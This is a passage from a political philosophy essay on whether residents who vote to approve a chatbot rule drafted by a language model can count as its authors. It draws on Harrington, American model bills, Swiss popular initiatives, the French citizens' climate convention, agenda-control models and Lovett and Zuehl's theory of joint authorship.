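A century before Rousseau, the English political writer James Harrington defended the same division of labour in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), with the example of two girls sharing a cake. One cuts it and the other chooses a piece. The girl who cuts will get whatever the other leaves, so she cuts evenly.

Harrington thought the whole secret of a republic lay in separating proposing from deciding. Among any twenty people, he supposed, about six will be wiser than the rest. These six should form a senate that debates and proposes, and the other fourteen should decide. The senate's proposals become law only when the people adopt them. A single council that did both would be like a girl who cuts a cake and also chooses the pieces, because it could keep everything for itself.

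Harrington did not require that a human draft the laws. On his reading of the Bible, God proposed the laws of ancient Israel, but they became law only when the people made a covenant to accept them. He did not want the people to amend proposals, or even to discuss them. He thought Sparta lasted so long because its assembly voted without debating, and that Athens was ruined because its assembly debated too often.

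When one girl cuts a cake and another chooses a piece, the first has a reason to cut evenly, because she will be left with the smaller piece if she doesn't. People who vote on a draft law, by contrast, can only accept it or keep the existing law. If the existing law is bad enough, they will accept a very lopsided draft. In the same way, a girl who could say "take this third, or neither of us gets any cake" would have no reason to cut evenly.

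### Drafting offices and model bills

Modern legislators leave much of their drafting to specialists. Pennsylvania's nonpartisan Legislative Reference Bureau drafts every bill for the state legislature, and in Wisconsin nonpartisan legal staff turn lawmakers' ideas into bills. Normally the legislator chooses the aim and the office writes the text, which the legislature can then amend. People still regard the legislators, not the office's lawyers, as the lawmakers. This arrangement is a helpful precedent for version B, where the language model does the work of the drafting office.

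The same offices sometimes process texts that outsiders have written. Pennsylvania's bureau often copies from model bills, which interest groups and think tanks write for legislators to use, although the legislator decides whether to keep the text. In March 2017 the office of the speaker of Wisconsin's Assembly sent the drafting staff a bill on free speech at universities, written by the Goldwater Institute, a conservative advocacy group, and asked for it to be "drafted as stated".

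These examples come from a two-year investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, USA Today and The Arizona Republic. The two newspapers used a computer program to compare known model bills with nearly a million bills from all 50 states and Congress. They found at least 10,000 near-copies from an eight-year period, and more than 2,100 of those had become law.

An outside group that writes a model bill chooses its aim as well as its words. Legislators can still amend the bill, but they are unlikely to use this power well if they don't know where it came from or what it says. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, had sponsored 72 such bills, all but one as a co-sponsor, and said he had no way of knowing where they came from. Members of his chamber recruit co-sponsors with a short memo that leaves out the bill's text. Reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of model bills around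 the country, and about half knew they had sponsored one. Five insisted that the bill was their own work, even though several passages matched the model almost word for word.

Some model bills have aims that few people would object to, such as making it easier for members of the military to vote, and all 2,100 are as much law in their states as any other statute. But a law whose sponsor had not read it is a poor example of a people governing itself, even if the vote followed the rules. Anyone who appeals to precedent against premise 2 therefore has to show more than that a vote took place.

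### The Swiss choice

Swiss citizens can decide how much of the drafting to do themselves. Under Article 139 of the Swiss Federal Constitution (1999), 100,000 voters can demand a change to the constitution if they all sign within 18 months. They may submit finished wording or a general proposal for parliament to put into words. Either way, citizens choose the aim, and any new text needs the approval of both the people and the cantons.

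Parliament may not alter an initiative that comes with finished wording. It can declare the initiative invalid on a few narrow grounds, advise voters to reject it, or offer a counter-proposal. The legal scholar Kley (2015) describes such an initiative as a motion from the people to the people, which pushes a concern through against parliament's will. If an initiative is only a general proposal and parliament agrees with its aim, parliament writes the amendment. If parliament disagrees, the people vote on whether to go ahead, and if they vote yes, parliament must write the amendment anyway.

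Version B is closer to the general proposal, which the Swiss hardly ever use. Nobody has submitted one since 1980, according to the parliamentary service's *Faktenblatt Volksinitiative* (2025). In 2003 voters approved a broader version, the "general popular initiative", but parliament never passed the legislation to put it into practice. In a report in the parliamentary service's records, a committee objected that the procedure could take over seven years and that outsiders would hardly be able to follow it. Voters removed the broader version from the constitution in 2009.

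People who collect 100,000 signatures evidently prefer to control the wording themselves rather than submit a general proposal for parliament to draft. This is only weak evidence that a text from parliament would be any less theirs, because the general proposal is also slower and many initiatives are meant to overrule parliament. An initiative with a finished text doesn't involve much collective writing either, since a committee fixes the wording before anyone signs, and the signatories and voters cannot change it. Its real advantage over the general proposal is that it gives citizens proposal power, since any group that finds enough supporters can put its own text on the ballot.

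### The lawyers of the French climate convention

In 2019 the French government convened 150 randomly chosen citizens as the Convention citoyenne pour le climat. The Prime Minister set the goal of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Over nine months the citizens chose measures to achieve it. A committee of ten then drafted the legal text for these measures. Its coordinator sat on the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and its other members included a law lecturer and an official from the ecology ministry.

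The committee was open about how much it had added. According to the Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Méthodologie suivie par le comité légistique pour réaliser la transcription juridique* (2020), some proposals had so little detail that the lawyers had to be "imaginative" about whom a measure should cover and how it should work. When the citizens' idea could not fit into existing law, they changed its literal terms to preserve its purpose. They sometimes offered variants that seemed more likely to be put into practice. But they declined to judge whether a measure was desirable, and most of their notes explained the reasons for the wording.

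The citizens had more control over the measures than over the lawyers' wording of them. Under the Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Règlement des votes* (2020), any member could propose an amendment to a measure in ordinary language, and it went forward if 20 members supported it. The lawyers' wording went into the final report unless at least 15 members of the relevant thematic group objected online. Members could therefore reject the wording but had no procedure for rewriting it, and silence counted as approval. The residents in version B approve the words of their rule much more explicitly than the Convention's members did.

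The convention's text was not final either. The government presented its own bill in February 2021. In the Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Analyse juridique PJL* (2021), the legal committee compared the bill's terms with its own. Parliament then debated the bill.

Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) were among 30 researchers permitted to observe the convention. In *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, they conclude that the citizens selected the ideas, that legal and technical advisers refined these into detailed proposals, and that the organisers' considerable influence did not impair the citizens' agency or freedom of choice. The citizens even took a carbon tax off the agenda. An earlier account of the same research, *Deliberating on Climate Action*, adds that a strong emphasis on consensus left little room for dissent. The citizens' silence is therefore weak evidence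 that they were enthusiastic about the legal wording.

If the observers are right, people can remain in charge of a rule without writing it. But the French citizens had nine months, chose the measures themselves and could amend them. This did more to make the proposals theirs than the fact that there were fewer than 15 objections.

### How much approval leaves to the drafter

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how far a drafter can exploit voters who can only say yes or no. Their drafter is someone like a school superintendent, who proposes a budget to local voters and wants the largest one they will accept. If the voters refuse, they get a fallback budget that the superintendent does not control.

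The same reasoning applies to the chatbot assembly. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how much attention the chatbot gives to the allegations of fraud. At 0 it never mentions them, and at 100 it describes all of them at length. Each resident has a favourite point on the scale and prefers whichever rule is closer to it. The median resident, who has as many people on one side as on the other, favours 50. The existing rule is at 20. Only one person may propose a new rule, and that person favours 90.

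A resident will vote for a draft *x* over the status quo *q* if her favourite point is on the draft's side of the midpoint between them. The draft wins a majority if the median resident *m* is on that side too:

$$\frac{x+q}{2}<m \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad x<2m-q$$

With *m* at 50 and *q* at 20, any draft above 20 and below 80 will pass. A draft at 90 would fail, because the midpoint would be 55 and more than half of the residents are below that. A draft at 79 puts the midpoint at 49.5, so the median resident and everyone above her vote yes. The proposer can therefore get a rule just short of 80. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes, which makes the limit 80 itself.)

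Suppose instead that anyone may propose an amendment. If someone offers 60 as an alternative to 79, everyone whose favourite point is below 69.5 will prefer it. Someone else can then propose a point closer to 50, and this can continue until the rule reaches 50, which no other point can beat in a majority vote. The voters and the majority requirement are the same as in the first procedure, but the result is 50 instead of 79.

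The proposer's advantage depends on how bad the status quo is. If the chatbot's existing rule were at 40, the limit would fall to 60. If it were at 5, the limit would rise to 95, and the proposer could get the full 90. Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that voters may do better if officials can act to some extent without asking them. Requiring people's approval for more decisions therefore does not always give them more control over the outcome. If the electoral commission could move the rule from 20 to 40 on its own authority, the proposer could no longer threaten the residents with 20, and the final result would be closer to what most of them want.

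Their paper derives these results but does not test them. It proposes a test using school districts in Oregon, where a formula based on each district's 1916 spending fixed how much it could levy without a vote. If the theory is right, districts that spent little in 1916 should now spend more, other things being equal, because their voters face a worse fallback.

In this model, the right to put a rival text on the ballot matters a great deal, but so does the voting method. Until 1987, Swiss voters who faced an initiative and a counter-proposal could reject both but could approve only one. If 35% favoured the initiative and 25% the counter-proposal, both would fail, even though 60% wanted a change. Voters can now approve both and say which they prefer if both pass.

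The proposer who favours 90 has to stop short of 80 only because the residents can tell where a draft lies on the scale. Lupia (1992) showed that if voters are at all uncertain, a monopoly proposer can, under some conditions, force them to choose between the status quo and the proposer's own favourite. Model bills show how a drafter might create such uncertainty. The Asbestos Transparency Act, which legislators introduced in at least 32 states and passed in 12, required people with an asbestos-related cancer to seek money from a compensation trust before they could sue a company, though its name suggests a measure to inform the public. The residents can easily read a one-sentence rule for a chatbot, but they will find it harder to foresee how the chatbot will apply it.

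Holding several rounds of drafting and voting can leave the residents less protected, as *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows. In its model, one person proposes a replacement for the current policy, a majority accepts or rejects it, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds. The proposer can adapt each proposal to the last vote. If the policies differ in at least three independent respects, the proposer can almost always get very close to her favourite policy, given enough rounds, even if the voters foresee every step.

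A small example from their paper shows how. There are four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, which the proposer prefers in that order, and *z* is the status quo. Three voters rank them as follows:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Voter 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Voter 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

The proposer first offers *y*, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to *z*. She then offers *x*, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to *y*, and finally *w*, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to *x*. A majority approves each step, yet all three voters like *w* less than *z*, where they began. Looking ahead doesn't protect the voters, because if they reject *y* in the first round, the proposer can still bring them to *x* in the two remaining rounds, and voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*.

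Version B also has more than one round, and rules for a chatbot can differ in many respects at once. But the Habermas Machine's groups choose among several drafts, and its designers trained it to write drafts that people would endorse, whereas the proposer in these models wants a particular result. A choice of drafts still protects people only if the drafts differ enough. For example, if the assembly's options were 72, 76 and 79, the median resident would get 72.

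### A drafter who offers 50

Now suppose that the sole drafter isn't trying to influence the residents' choice and proposes 50. They approve it by a large majority and get the same rule that open amendment would have produced, so nobody can object to its content on the majority's behalf.

Yet the drafter could have won approval for any rule above 20 and below 80. If the drafter had preferred 35 or 70, the residents would have approved that instead, by much the same vote. Their approval ruled out only the extremes, and the choice within that range depended on the drafter's good will. Under open amendment, the residents' preferences determine the exact rule. If the median resident moved from 50 to 40, amendments would move the rule to 40, but a drafter who did not notice the change could keep offering 50 and still win.

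A defender of version B can reply that the model drafts from the residents' own paragraphs, so if their opinions moved towards 40, its drafts should move too. This is a good reply, and it distinguishes version B from Rousseau's lawgiver, who does not have to consult anyone before drafting. The rule then depends on the residents' opinions at the drafting stage as well as in the vote, but only as long as the drafts reflect those opinions faithfully. The vote cannot show whether they do, because an unfaithful draft at 65 would also pass.

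The residents would be safer if they could propose their own text as an alternative to the model's. In version A anyone can submit a sentence, and with 100 people writing, at least one sentence will probably land near 50. Romer and Rosenthal say that a sole proposer's power comes from "barriers to entry" for rival proposals, and version A has almost none. By this reasoning, it matters less that the postal worker wrote the winning sentence than that the other 99 people could have competed with it. An assembly could use a machine and still have this benefit if its rules let residents enter their own drafts in the same ballot. The power to amend what others produce is also the basis of a separate account of legitimacy, which does not require authorship.

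### Whether it matters that the drafter is a machine

None of these calculations depends on what kind of drafter wrote the text. Someone who accepts that peoples can make a human drafter's text their own might still object to a machine drafting it, for several possible reasons.

Foreigners wrote laws for Greek towns, and lobbyists write bills for states where they do not live, so a language model would not be the first drafter from outside the people. Rousseau even considered outside drafters an advantage, because he expected drafters who held power to write their private aims into the law. His reasoning gives the residents grounds to ask who owns the model, especially if the company that owns it also sells the AI system the rule is for. They would have the same grounds for concern if the company's lawyers wrote the draft.

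Accountability looks more promising. An assembly can question a human drafter, and an employer can dismiss one who slips something into a text. In practice, though, even the sponsors of model bills often don't know who wrote them, and voters could hardly punish the writers. An official of the American Legislative Exchange Council, an industry-backed group that produces many such bills, told reporters that voters hold the legislator to account. Similarly, in version B, the electoral commission chose the machine and can answer for that choice. A model can also write notes on its reasoning, as the French lawyers did, though its stated reasons, like a person's, may not be the ones that shaped the wording. But a machine has nothing to lose, so all the pressure to draft honestly has to fall on the people who build it and those who choose to use it. When a human drafter is anonymous, an investigator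 can at least sometimes find the person.

Saying that a machine has no intentions doesn't help either. Law may not need an intending author, and Wisconsin's staff were not expressing any intention about free speech when they prepared a bill "as stated". A proposer doesn't need intentions to have proposal power, either. If training has made a model tend to write drafts near 70, the residents will end up near 70, whether or not the model has intentions. A human drafter's intentions can also be the problem, as the asbestos bill shows.

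Critics might worry that an assembly would come to depend on its model and be unable to replace it. New legislators already depend on outside drafters. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that less experienced lawmakers were more likely to use copied bills. A model should be easier to replace than a drafting office, since an assembly could run another company's model on the same opinions in minutes. But in version B the commission makes this choice, and the residents cannot replace the model unless the rules let them.

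The difference that holds up best is that one model can draft for many assemblies. Suppose fifty assemblies each have a median member at 50 and a status quo at 20. If each has its own drafter, one rule may come out at 40 and another at 65, and these leanings will partly cancel out across the country. If all fifty use a single model that leans towards 60, all fifty rules will come out at 60. A majority in each assembly will have approved its rule, but no assembly could detect the pattern from its own vote.

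Human drafters have done this too. The Goldwater Institute and a for-profit chain of cancer centres promoted the "Right to Try" bill, on access to experimental medicines, and forty-one states passed versions of it. But model bills can be traced because legislators copy their wording. The newspapers' program found them by looking for matching text, and it missed bills that expressed the same idea in different words. A language model writes new sentences for each assembly from that assembly's own opinions, so the same leaning could appear in fifty rules that have hardly a phrase in common. To find it, someone would need access to both the drafts and the opinions behind them, and would have to compare the two across many assemblies. Using several models would help less than it seems if they had been trained on much the same text.

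## Joint authorship: when a rule expresses what people intend together

Voters who approve someone else's draft do not write it, but their votes put it into force. Lovett and Zuehl's *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* (2022) gives probably the most exact account of how such voters could still be a law's authors.

Lovett and Zuehl begin with private life. In their view, a person is autonomous when she authors her own life, so that her career and marriage express her aims. Choosing one's spouse is valuable, even if a lottery would have picked someone just as suitable. Laws also shape how people live, and Lovett and Zuehl think authoring these is valuable too. Democracy makes this possible by connecting what citizens choose with what the state does.

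The philosopher Niko Kolodny and several others object that a citizen cannot author a law because she does not control it. She decides whom to marry, but on taxation she has one vote among millions. Lovett and Zuehl agree that citizens cannot all have individual control over the same law, but they deny that authorship always requires it. Suppose two housemates decide together to paint their house blue, and then paint it. Neither controls the colour alone, yet it would be odd to say it has no author. Lovett and Zuehl call the housemates joint authors because the colour expresses an intention they share.

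### Sharing an intention

Their account of shared intentions adapts the work of another philosopher, Michael Bratman. A group has a joint intention to do something when it meets three conditions:

1. Each member aims at the group's doing it. Both housemates want it to be the case that they paint the house blue together.
2. Each member has a plan to contribute, and the plans are compatible. One will paint the front and back, and the other will paint the sides.
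3. The members are mutually responsive. Most of them are disposed to carry out their plans just in case they think enough others will do the same for their own effort to help. Neither housemate would paint her part if she knew the other would leave his bare.

Chapman, in *Shared Agency and the Ethics of Democracy*, uses the example of a novel to show what a shared aim adds to separate ones. Two people who each intend to write a novel may well produce two, but if they intend to write one together, each has to leave the other a part in writing it. Chapman also keeps Bratman's further requirement that everyone knows the conditions hold. Lovett and Zuehl consider this too demanding for large groups and leave open what should replace it.

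They apply the theory to the creation of Social Security in the United States. They suppose that by 1932 many Democratic voters intended to bring it about together, and planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt if they thought enough others might too. If this joint intention led to his victory, the party's large majorities in Congress and the 1935 law, those voters were joint authors of Social Security, even though hardly any of them can have written any of the statute.

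For people to author a result together, their joint intention must help cause it, and the causal path must not be "deviant". Philosophers call a path deviant when an intention leads to what a person intended by a route that makes it doubtful whether she did it. Lovett and Zuehl give the example of a third party who constantly arranges the world so that people's joint intentions come true. They think the outcome may not express those intentions, although they admit that deviance is hard to define.

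The aims must also be authentic. People who are alienated from their aims, or were manipulated into holding them, are in a poor position to author anything. Finally, people need options that they themselves regard as decent and importantly different. A shopper choosing among five hundred nearly identical cereals has little room for authorship, and neither does someone who must become an engineer or be shot.

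A group can lack options even when each member can imagine many. The labourers who built the pyramids could not decide to build cubes, because the authorities would have executed anyone who started to organise the others. A group can also seem to have an option that it lacks. For example, voters might elect a right-wing party when a foreign power would have staged a coup had they elected the Communists. Lovett and Zuehl regard these voters' joint authorship as impaired, even though they got the government they wanted.

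A group can meet all of these conditions and still author a foolish rule, just as a person can choose to enter a foolish marriage.

### Perfect laws from an algorithm

If approval alone made people authors, they could author laws that they had no part in making. Lovett and Zuehl try to show what such laws would lack with a thought experiment from Zuehl's *Collective Self-Determination* (2016). A reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws, and a country could replace its legislature with this algorithm. They grant that an unjust society would have weighty reasons to make the change, but they think the society would lose something of democratic value.

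They conclude by elimination that something is lost because citizens no longer shape their laws. The results can't explain the loss, since the laws are perfect. Inequality, the focus of theories such as Kolodny's and Daniel Viehoff's, doesn't seem to explain it either, because everyone is equally powerless and nobody rules over anyone else. Self-government might also matter because it protects people from coercion, but an algorithm plausibly can't coerce anyone. Zuehl's dissertation describes what citizens would miss as the ability to see their institutions as extensions of their own agency.

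The argument depends on readers feeling that something would be lost. Some philosophers find the case too fantastic to judge, so Lovett and Zuehl offer a more familiar one. Many people think that a constitution that is very hard to change is in some way undemocratic, even though its writers are dead and can no longer dominate anyone. Kolodny replies that if such a constitution is a problem, it is only because of its effects.

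The feeling is also less widespread than the argument might suggest. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. The paper discusses an imaginary "algocrat", an AI system that governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. Lechterman accepts that people under an algocrat might feel alienated from a world they had not made, but finds it unclear how much this should count against a dramatic reduction in injustice. The survey doesn't refute Lovett and Zuehl, because people can give up something valuable for something better, or may simply dislike their politicians.

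This algorithm does not ask for anyone's opinion or put its laws to a vote, so it is very different from Version B of the chatbot assembly. An example in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater 2025) is closer to Version B. Slater imagines an AI lawmaker called Landru that follows public opinion through surveys and social media and adjusts the laws to suit. After a referendum gives it full power, it no longer needs anyone's approval. Slater argues that the public has not authorised Landru's decisions, even if the public would have made the same ones. Similarly, an employer can reasonably object to an assistant who orders new furniture without asking, even if the employer would have requested it later anyway.

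Landru is a harder case for Lovett and Zuehl than the deity's algorithm, because people's wishes help cause its laws. But people who complain about rents on social media are not carrying out a plan to make law. Landru looks much like the third party who arranges the world to fulfil everyone's intentions. The residents in version B, by contrast, write their paragraphs in order to set a rule, and they vote on the result.

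This affects premise 2, the claim that endorsing a text one did not write is not the same as authoring it. Lovett and Zuehl would accept the premise if endorsing a text means only approving of it, since they say authorship takes more than that. But they also think referendums and initiatives can express citizens' joint intentions, and most people who vote in a referendum did not help write it. Voting can therefore be authorship when people vote as their part in a shared plan and their votes help decide the outcome.

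Lovett and Zuehl's theory gives less support to premise 1, that legitimacy requires authorship. They argue that joint authorship is part of what makes democracy valuable, and they treat it as a matter of degree. They do not argue that a law must be jointly authored to be legitimately imposed. They also think that joint authorship is compatible with John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, and they rely on a separate value of equality to explain what is wrong with the proposal. But in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, Lovett (2020) does argue that a state's legitimacy is less secure when its citizens cannot achieve this kind of autonomy.

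### The two assemblies, condition by condition

Lovett and Zuehl do not discuss rules drafted by a language model. The verdicts in this table are an interpretation of their theory, and they might not accept all of them.

| Condition | Version A: residents write the candidates | Version B: a model writes the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared aim | All can aim to set a rule together, but only some aim at the winning one | The same |
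| Compatible plans | Submit sentences and vote | Submit paragraphs, rank drafts, criticise and approve |
| Mutual responsiveness | Residents can respond to one another's sentences when they vote | Residents respond to the model's drafts but not directly to one another |
| Causal contribution | One resident supplies the words, and votes put them into force | Paragraphs and critiques may shape the words, and votes put them into force |
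| No deviant path | Met | Depends on how closely the drafts follow what residents wrote |
| Authentic aims | At risk from political leaders | At risk from political leaders and from the model's wording |
| Decent and different options | Up to 100 sentences, some of them alike | A few drafts, possibly very alike |

In both versions, most residents cannot aim at the winning sentence until they have read it. This doesn't undermine their joint authorship, because the value that Lovett and Zuehl describe lies in authoring one's political affairs, which doesn't require writing the sentence. The residents together make the sentence the rule. In version A the postal worker also wrote the sentence alone, but that doesn't make the rule any more the work of the other 99.

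Mutual responsiveness doesn't require conversation. Roosevelt's supporters marked their ballots alone, but they were responsive because each would vote for him if enough others seemed likely to. A resident who types her paragraph in private is responsive in the same way if she writes it because she expects others to do their part, but not if she would have filled in the form regardless, as people often do with surveys.

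Lovett and Zuehl also give the example of a jazz quartet, whose members respond to each other much more closely. When the drummer changes tempo, so does the clarinettist. Residents in version B can't respond to each other this way, because only the model receives what everyone has written. It adjusts the text to all of them, and they adjust to the text. If part of the value of joint authorship comes from adjusting to other people, the model does much of that adjusting for the residents in version B. In version A, residents can at least read each other's sentences and move their support to one that others also seem to like. An assembly could remove most of this difference by letting residents read some of one another's paragraphs before writing their critiques.

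Chapman thinks citizens of a large democracy can't realistically respond to one another as closely as members of a small group do, and that they need common authorities to coordinate them. Citizens inherit most of their institutions or accept them from officials, but Chapman thinks they can still make these institutions their own. To do so, they must follow the institutions because of the connection to the shared goal of self-rule, and revise them when they stop serving that goal. By this standard, the residents could make a procedure centred on a language model their own even though the commission designed it, but they would need some way to change it.

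### Whether the model is a deviant path

Suppose a neighbour overhears the two housemates discussing their plan and paints the house blue while they are out buying paint. Their intention caused the result and matches it, but they did not paint the house. If they had hired the neighbour, they would have a good claim to have authored its colour. The residents in version B know that a model will write the drafts, and they give it their paragraphs for that purpose, so their case looks more like hiring the neighbour than being overheard.

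Unlike a hired painter, who uses the colour she is given, the Habermas Machine looks for wording that people will approve. Tessler and colleagues analysed how much each part of the system contributed and found that the simulated election was most responsible for high endorsement.

Looking for a rule that people will approve can produce one that doesn't do what they asked for. Half the residents might want the chatbot to describe the allegations of fraud, while the other half want it to leave them out. A draft telling it to "give relevant context" might win more support than any draft that settled the question, because each side could think it had won. The residents would have approved the rule and put it into force with their votes, but whoever trains the chatbot to apply it would make the choice they cared about. This is close to the case of the third party who arranges things to people's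 satisfaction, though here the residents may not stay satisfied.

A human mediator and the winning sentence in version A can be just as vague. The deviance, if there is any, comes from choosing words for their predicted popularity, no matter who chooses them. Someone could test for it by changing what the residents ask for and checking whether the drafts change to match. If very different paragraphs kept producing the same agreeable sentence, the residents' intentions would have little influence on its content.

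### Near-identical drafts

Several drafts that one model writes from the same paragraphs could easily differ as little as the five hundred cereals. The Habermas Machine's voting rule stops near-copies from splitting their support, but it cannot make them more different. Lovett and Zuehl let the people choosing judge whether their options differ in ways that matter. "Mention any court challenge" and "mention any court challenge still open" are almost the same rule to an outsider, but the difference matters to residents who think the courts dismissed a good case too quickly.

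The pyramid example points to a less obvious weakness of version B. Suppose 60 of the 100 residents would be happiest if the chatbot declined to answer and referred people to the commission's website. Each assumes that hardly anyone agrees with her, so she writes about her second choice. Because nobody requests the rule they all prefer, the model has no basis for drafting it, and because the residents write in private, they never discover that they are a majority. Nobody has threatened them, but they cannot coordinate on the option they prefer. In version A, only one resident needs to submit the sentence for the other 59 to find it and vote for it.

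The residents also need a tolerable alternative to approving the text, since a bad enough fallback would make them accept almost any draft. A hidden veto like the foreign coup would also weaken their authorship in both versions. If the commission had privately decided to accept only one outcome, the residents would not be its full authors even if they chose it.

### Where the aims came from

The condition of authentic aims is hard for any real electorate to satisfy. Lovett argues that citizens must know what their political choices will lead to and must make them suitably independently of other people's influence. He cites evidence that citizens often don't meet these requirements. In 1979, for example, fewer than a third of Americans could correctly say that President Carter wanted to cut defence spending.

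On independence, he draws on work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who used repeated surveys of the same people. Before the first presidential debate of 2000, about 70% of the public supported letting people invest their Social Security contributions in the stock market. In the debate George W. Bush defended the idea and Al Gore opposed it. Almost all of Gore's strongest supporters who learned his position then adopted it, while Bush supporters who had been against the idea became much more likely to favour it.

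Residents who have just lived through a disputed referendum would probably bring similar loyalties to the assembly, whichever version it used. Writing their own sentences would not keep those loyalties out, because people can state a party's position in their own words.

In Version B, the drafts themselves also influence members. Tessler and colleagues found that groups were less divided after the mediation than before it, so some members must have changed their minds. Their new aims are as authentic as any if the statements showed them reasons they had missed, but less so if fluent wording made a compromise seem more sensible than it was. Either could explain the fall in disagreement.

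### What the losers author

The examples of the housemates and the quartet are persuasive partly because everyone in them wants the same thing. In politics some people lose, and a policy that defeats their aims can hardly express those aims, so it seems that only the winners govern themselves.

Lovett and Zuehl accept much of this. They think winners enjoy more self-government than losers, permanent minorities enjoy relatively little, and a deeply divided society can achieve less of it than a united one. They see this as a reason to make more decisions in smaller communities, which tend to contain less disagreement. But they deny that losers author nothing, because today's losers often won earlier votes and much of the law in force still reflects those victories.

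This reply does not work for the chatbot assembly, which meets once and sets one rule, so a resident who loses there has no earlier victories.

Their other, more useful reply is that people who disagree about the details of a policy may agree about its general character, and can jointly author that. Britons may dispute whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service while sharing the intention that it exist. In the assembly, a resident who wanted the chatbot to describe every allegation may still share the intention that it state the certified result and not hide legal disputes. She can then be an author of that much of the rule.

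The same idea helps describe what voters do when one drafter controls the text. In the earlier example, the residents would have approved any draft above 20 and below 80 on the scale. Their vote can make them authors of the decision to give the allegations more attention than before, but it is much harder to call them authors of the exact figure, which the drafter chose. If a model writes the text and the residents only approve it, they may author the rule's general character but not its details.

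How much this matters depends on where people disagree. If everyone in the assembly cares only that the chatbot tells the truth about the result, they can leave the details to a model. But the instruction to mention court challenges "still open" leaves out every case that the courts have dismissed, and in a disputed referendum people may fight over whether the chatbot should mention those cases.

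Version B could have an advantage here, because a system that searches for widely acceptable wording should leave fewer people on the losing side. According to Tessler and colleagues, the Habermas Machine's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, and the statements it wrote after the critiques gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. More residents might therefore find some of their own views in a rule from version B, provided its wording is definite.

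Chapman compares citizens to the members of a losing football team, who intended to play the match but did not intend the goals that beat them. Citizens can likewise intend to govern themselves together without intending every law that results. Chapman thinks they are still morally implicated in the laws they did not intend, because they helped make those laws possible. A resident who is outvoted could therefore share responsibility for the assembly's rule without being one of its authors.

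### One contribution among many

Another objection is that in a country of 300 million people, each citizen has so little influence on a law that her authorship may seem worthless. Lovett and Zuehl say this assumes that a person's authorship is proportional to her individual influence, and they reject the assumption. On their account, the influence of the joint intention is what matters, and sharing an intention among many people does not reduce its influence and usually increases it.

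Joint intentions require each author to have some influence, however small. They are made up of individual intentions, each of which contributes to the result, just as the momentum of every atom in a brick contributes when the brick breaks a window.

Critics might reply that if sharing authorship does so little harm, people should not mind putting their choice of spouse to a national vote. Lovett and Zuehl answer that a person would often lose such a vote, and could easily have lost even when she won. They conclude that individual authorship is more secure than joint authorship, which is a general reason to prefer it. This concedes something to the critics, since a citizen's authorship of the law is always insecure in this way, although only a dictator could be the sole author of a country's laws.

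A vote has some influence because someone counts it, but a model might produce the same drafts without a paragraph that a resident gives it. To check this, Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a system that would remove a participant's contribution, generate the clause again and compare the results. The system would also measure how similar the clause is to each contribution. It could then show people which contributions had probably influenced the clause, such as numbers 47 and 92, with an estimate of confidence. Participants could also challenge clauses that misrepresented them.

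If the test removed only one contribution at a time, it could badly underestimate people's influence. Suppose again that 15 residents asked for the clause naming the certifying body. Removing any one of their paragraphs would probably leave the clause in place, because the other 14 would still ask for it. None of the 15 would then count as having contributed, even though the clause would disappear if all their paragraphs were removed.

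Lovett and Zuehl identify the same mistake in the objection that individual votes cause nothing because changing one almost never changes who wins an election. Everyone who votes for the winner contributes to the victory, even if it would have happened without her vote. To find out whether the residents contributed to a clause, the test would have to remove whole groups of similar paragraphs. It would also have to generate each draft many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

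### Everyone outside the assembly

Lovett and Zuehl's theory has its most awkward consequence for people who take no direct part in making policy. They argue that a "lottocracy", which chooses legislators by lot, would prevent most citizens from authoring policy. Elections let the wishes of millions affect what the government does, whereas a lottery would limit that influence to the people it selects, and no workable chamber could hold more than a tiny fraction of the public.

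Defenders of such chambers often say that the selected citizens decide as everyone else would with the same information. Lovett and Zuehl think this is irrelevant, because what people would want under other conditions has not caused anything. Cristina Lafont, another critic of mini-publics, objects instead to the deference they demand from everyone else.

The argument counts equally against versions A and B. The millions who will question the chatbot did not influence the rule, whether a postal worker or a model wrote it. A defender of the assembly could answer that Lovett and Zuehl are criticising a whole system of government. A single assembly in a country with elections, the defender could say, does less damage, since voters can still elect a government that abolishes the assembly or changes its rule. But this power gives voters only limited authorship. Lovett and Zuehl discuss a similar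 case, small societies whose elders rule only as long as people accept them. Those people author the fact that the elders rule, but not what the elders decide, unless they also determine those decisions.

Slater makes the same complaint about lottocracy and Landru, and suggests the same remedy for both. The assembly or the AI system drafts a law and explains the reasons for it, and then the public votes. A single vote to grant power would not be enough, because autonomy depends on how people live over time. Voters must also know enough to be responsible for the result. If the AI system wrote the law, people would need access to the reasons for choosing it over the alternatives, although experts could explain these to everyone else. Ireland, for example, held a referendum on abortion after a citizens' assembly had considered the question.

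A referendum on the chatbot rule would give the public a causal role in adopting it, and so a chance of joint authorship. But in both versions, voters would receive a finished text. In a country of millions, only 100 people would have Version A's main advantages, which are that residents can propose rival sentences and find out which ones others support.

The commission could share those advantages more widely by letting everyone submit sentences and asking each person to vote on a small selection, as Polis does. Or it could invite everyone to write a paragraph for the model. Far more people could then influence the text than if 100 residents wrote it by hand, as long as the model did not produce much the same draft whatever they wrote.

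## Reasons, endorsement and deference in deliberative theory

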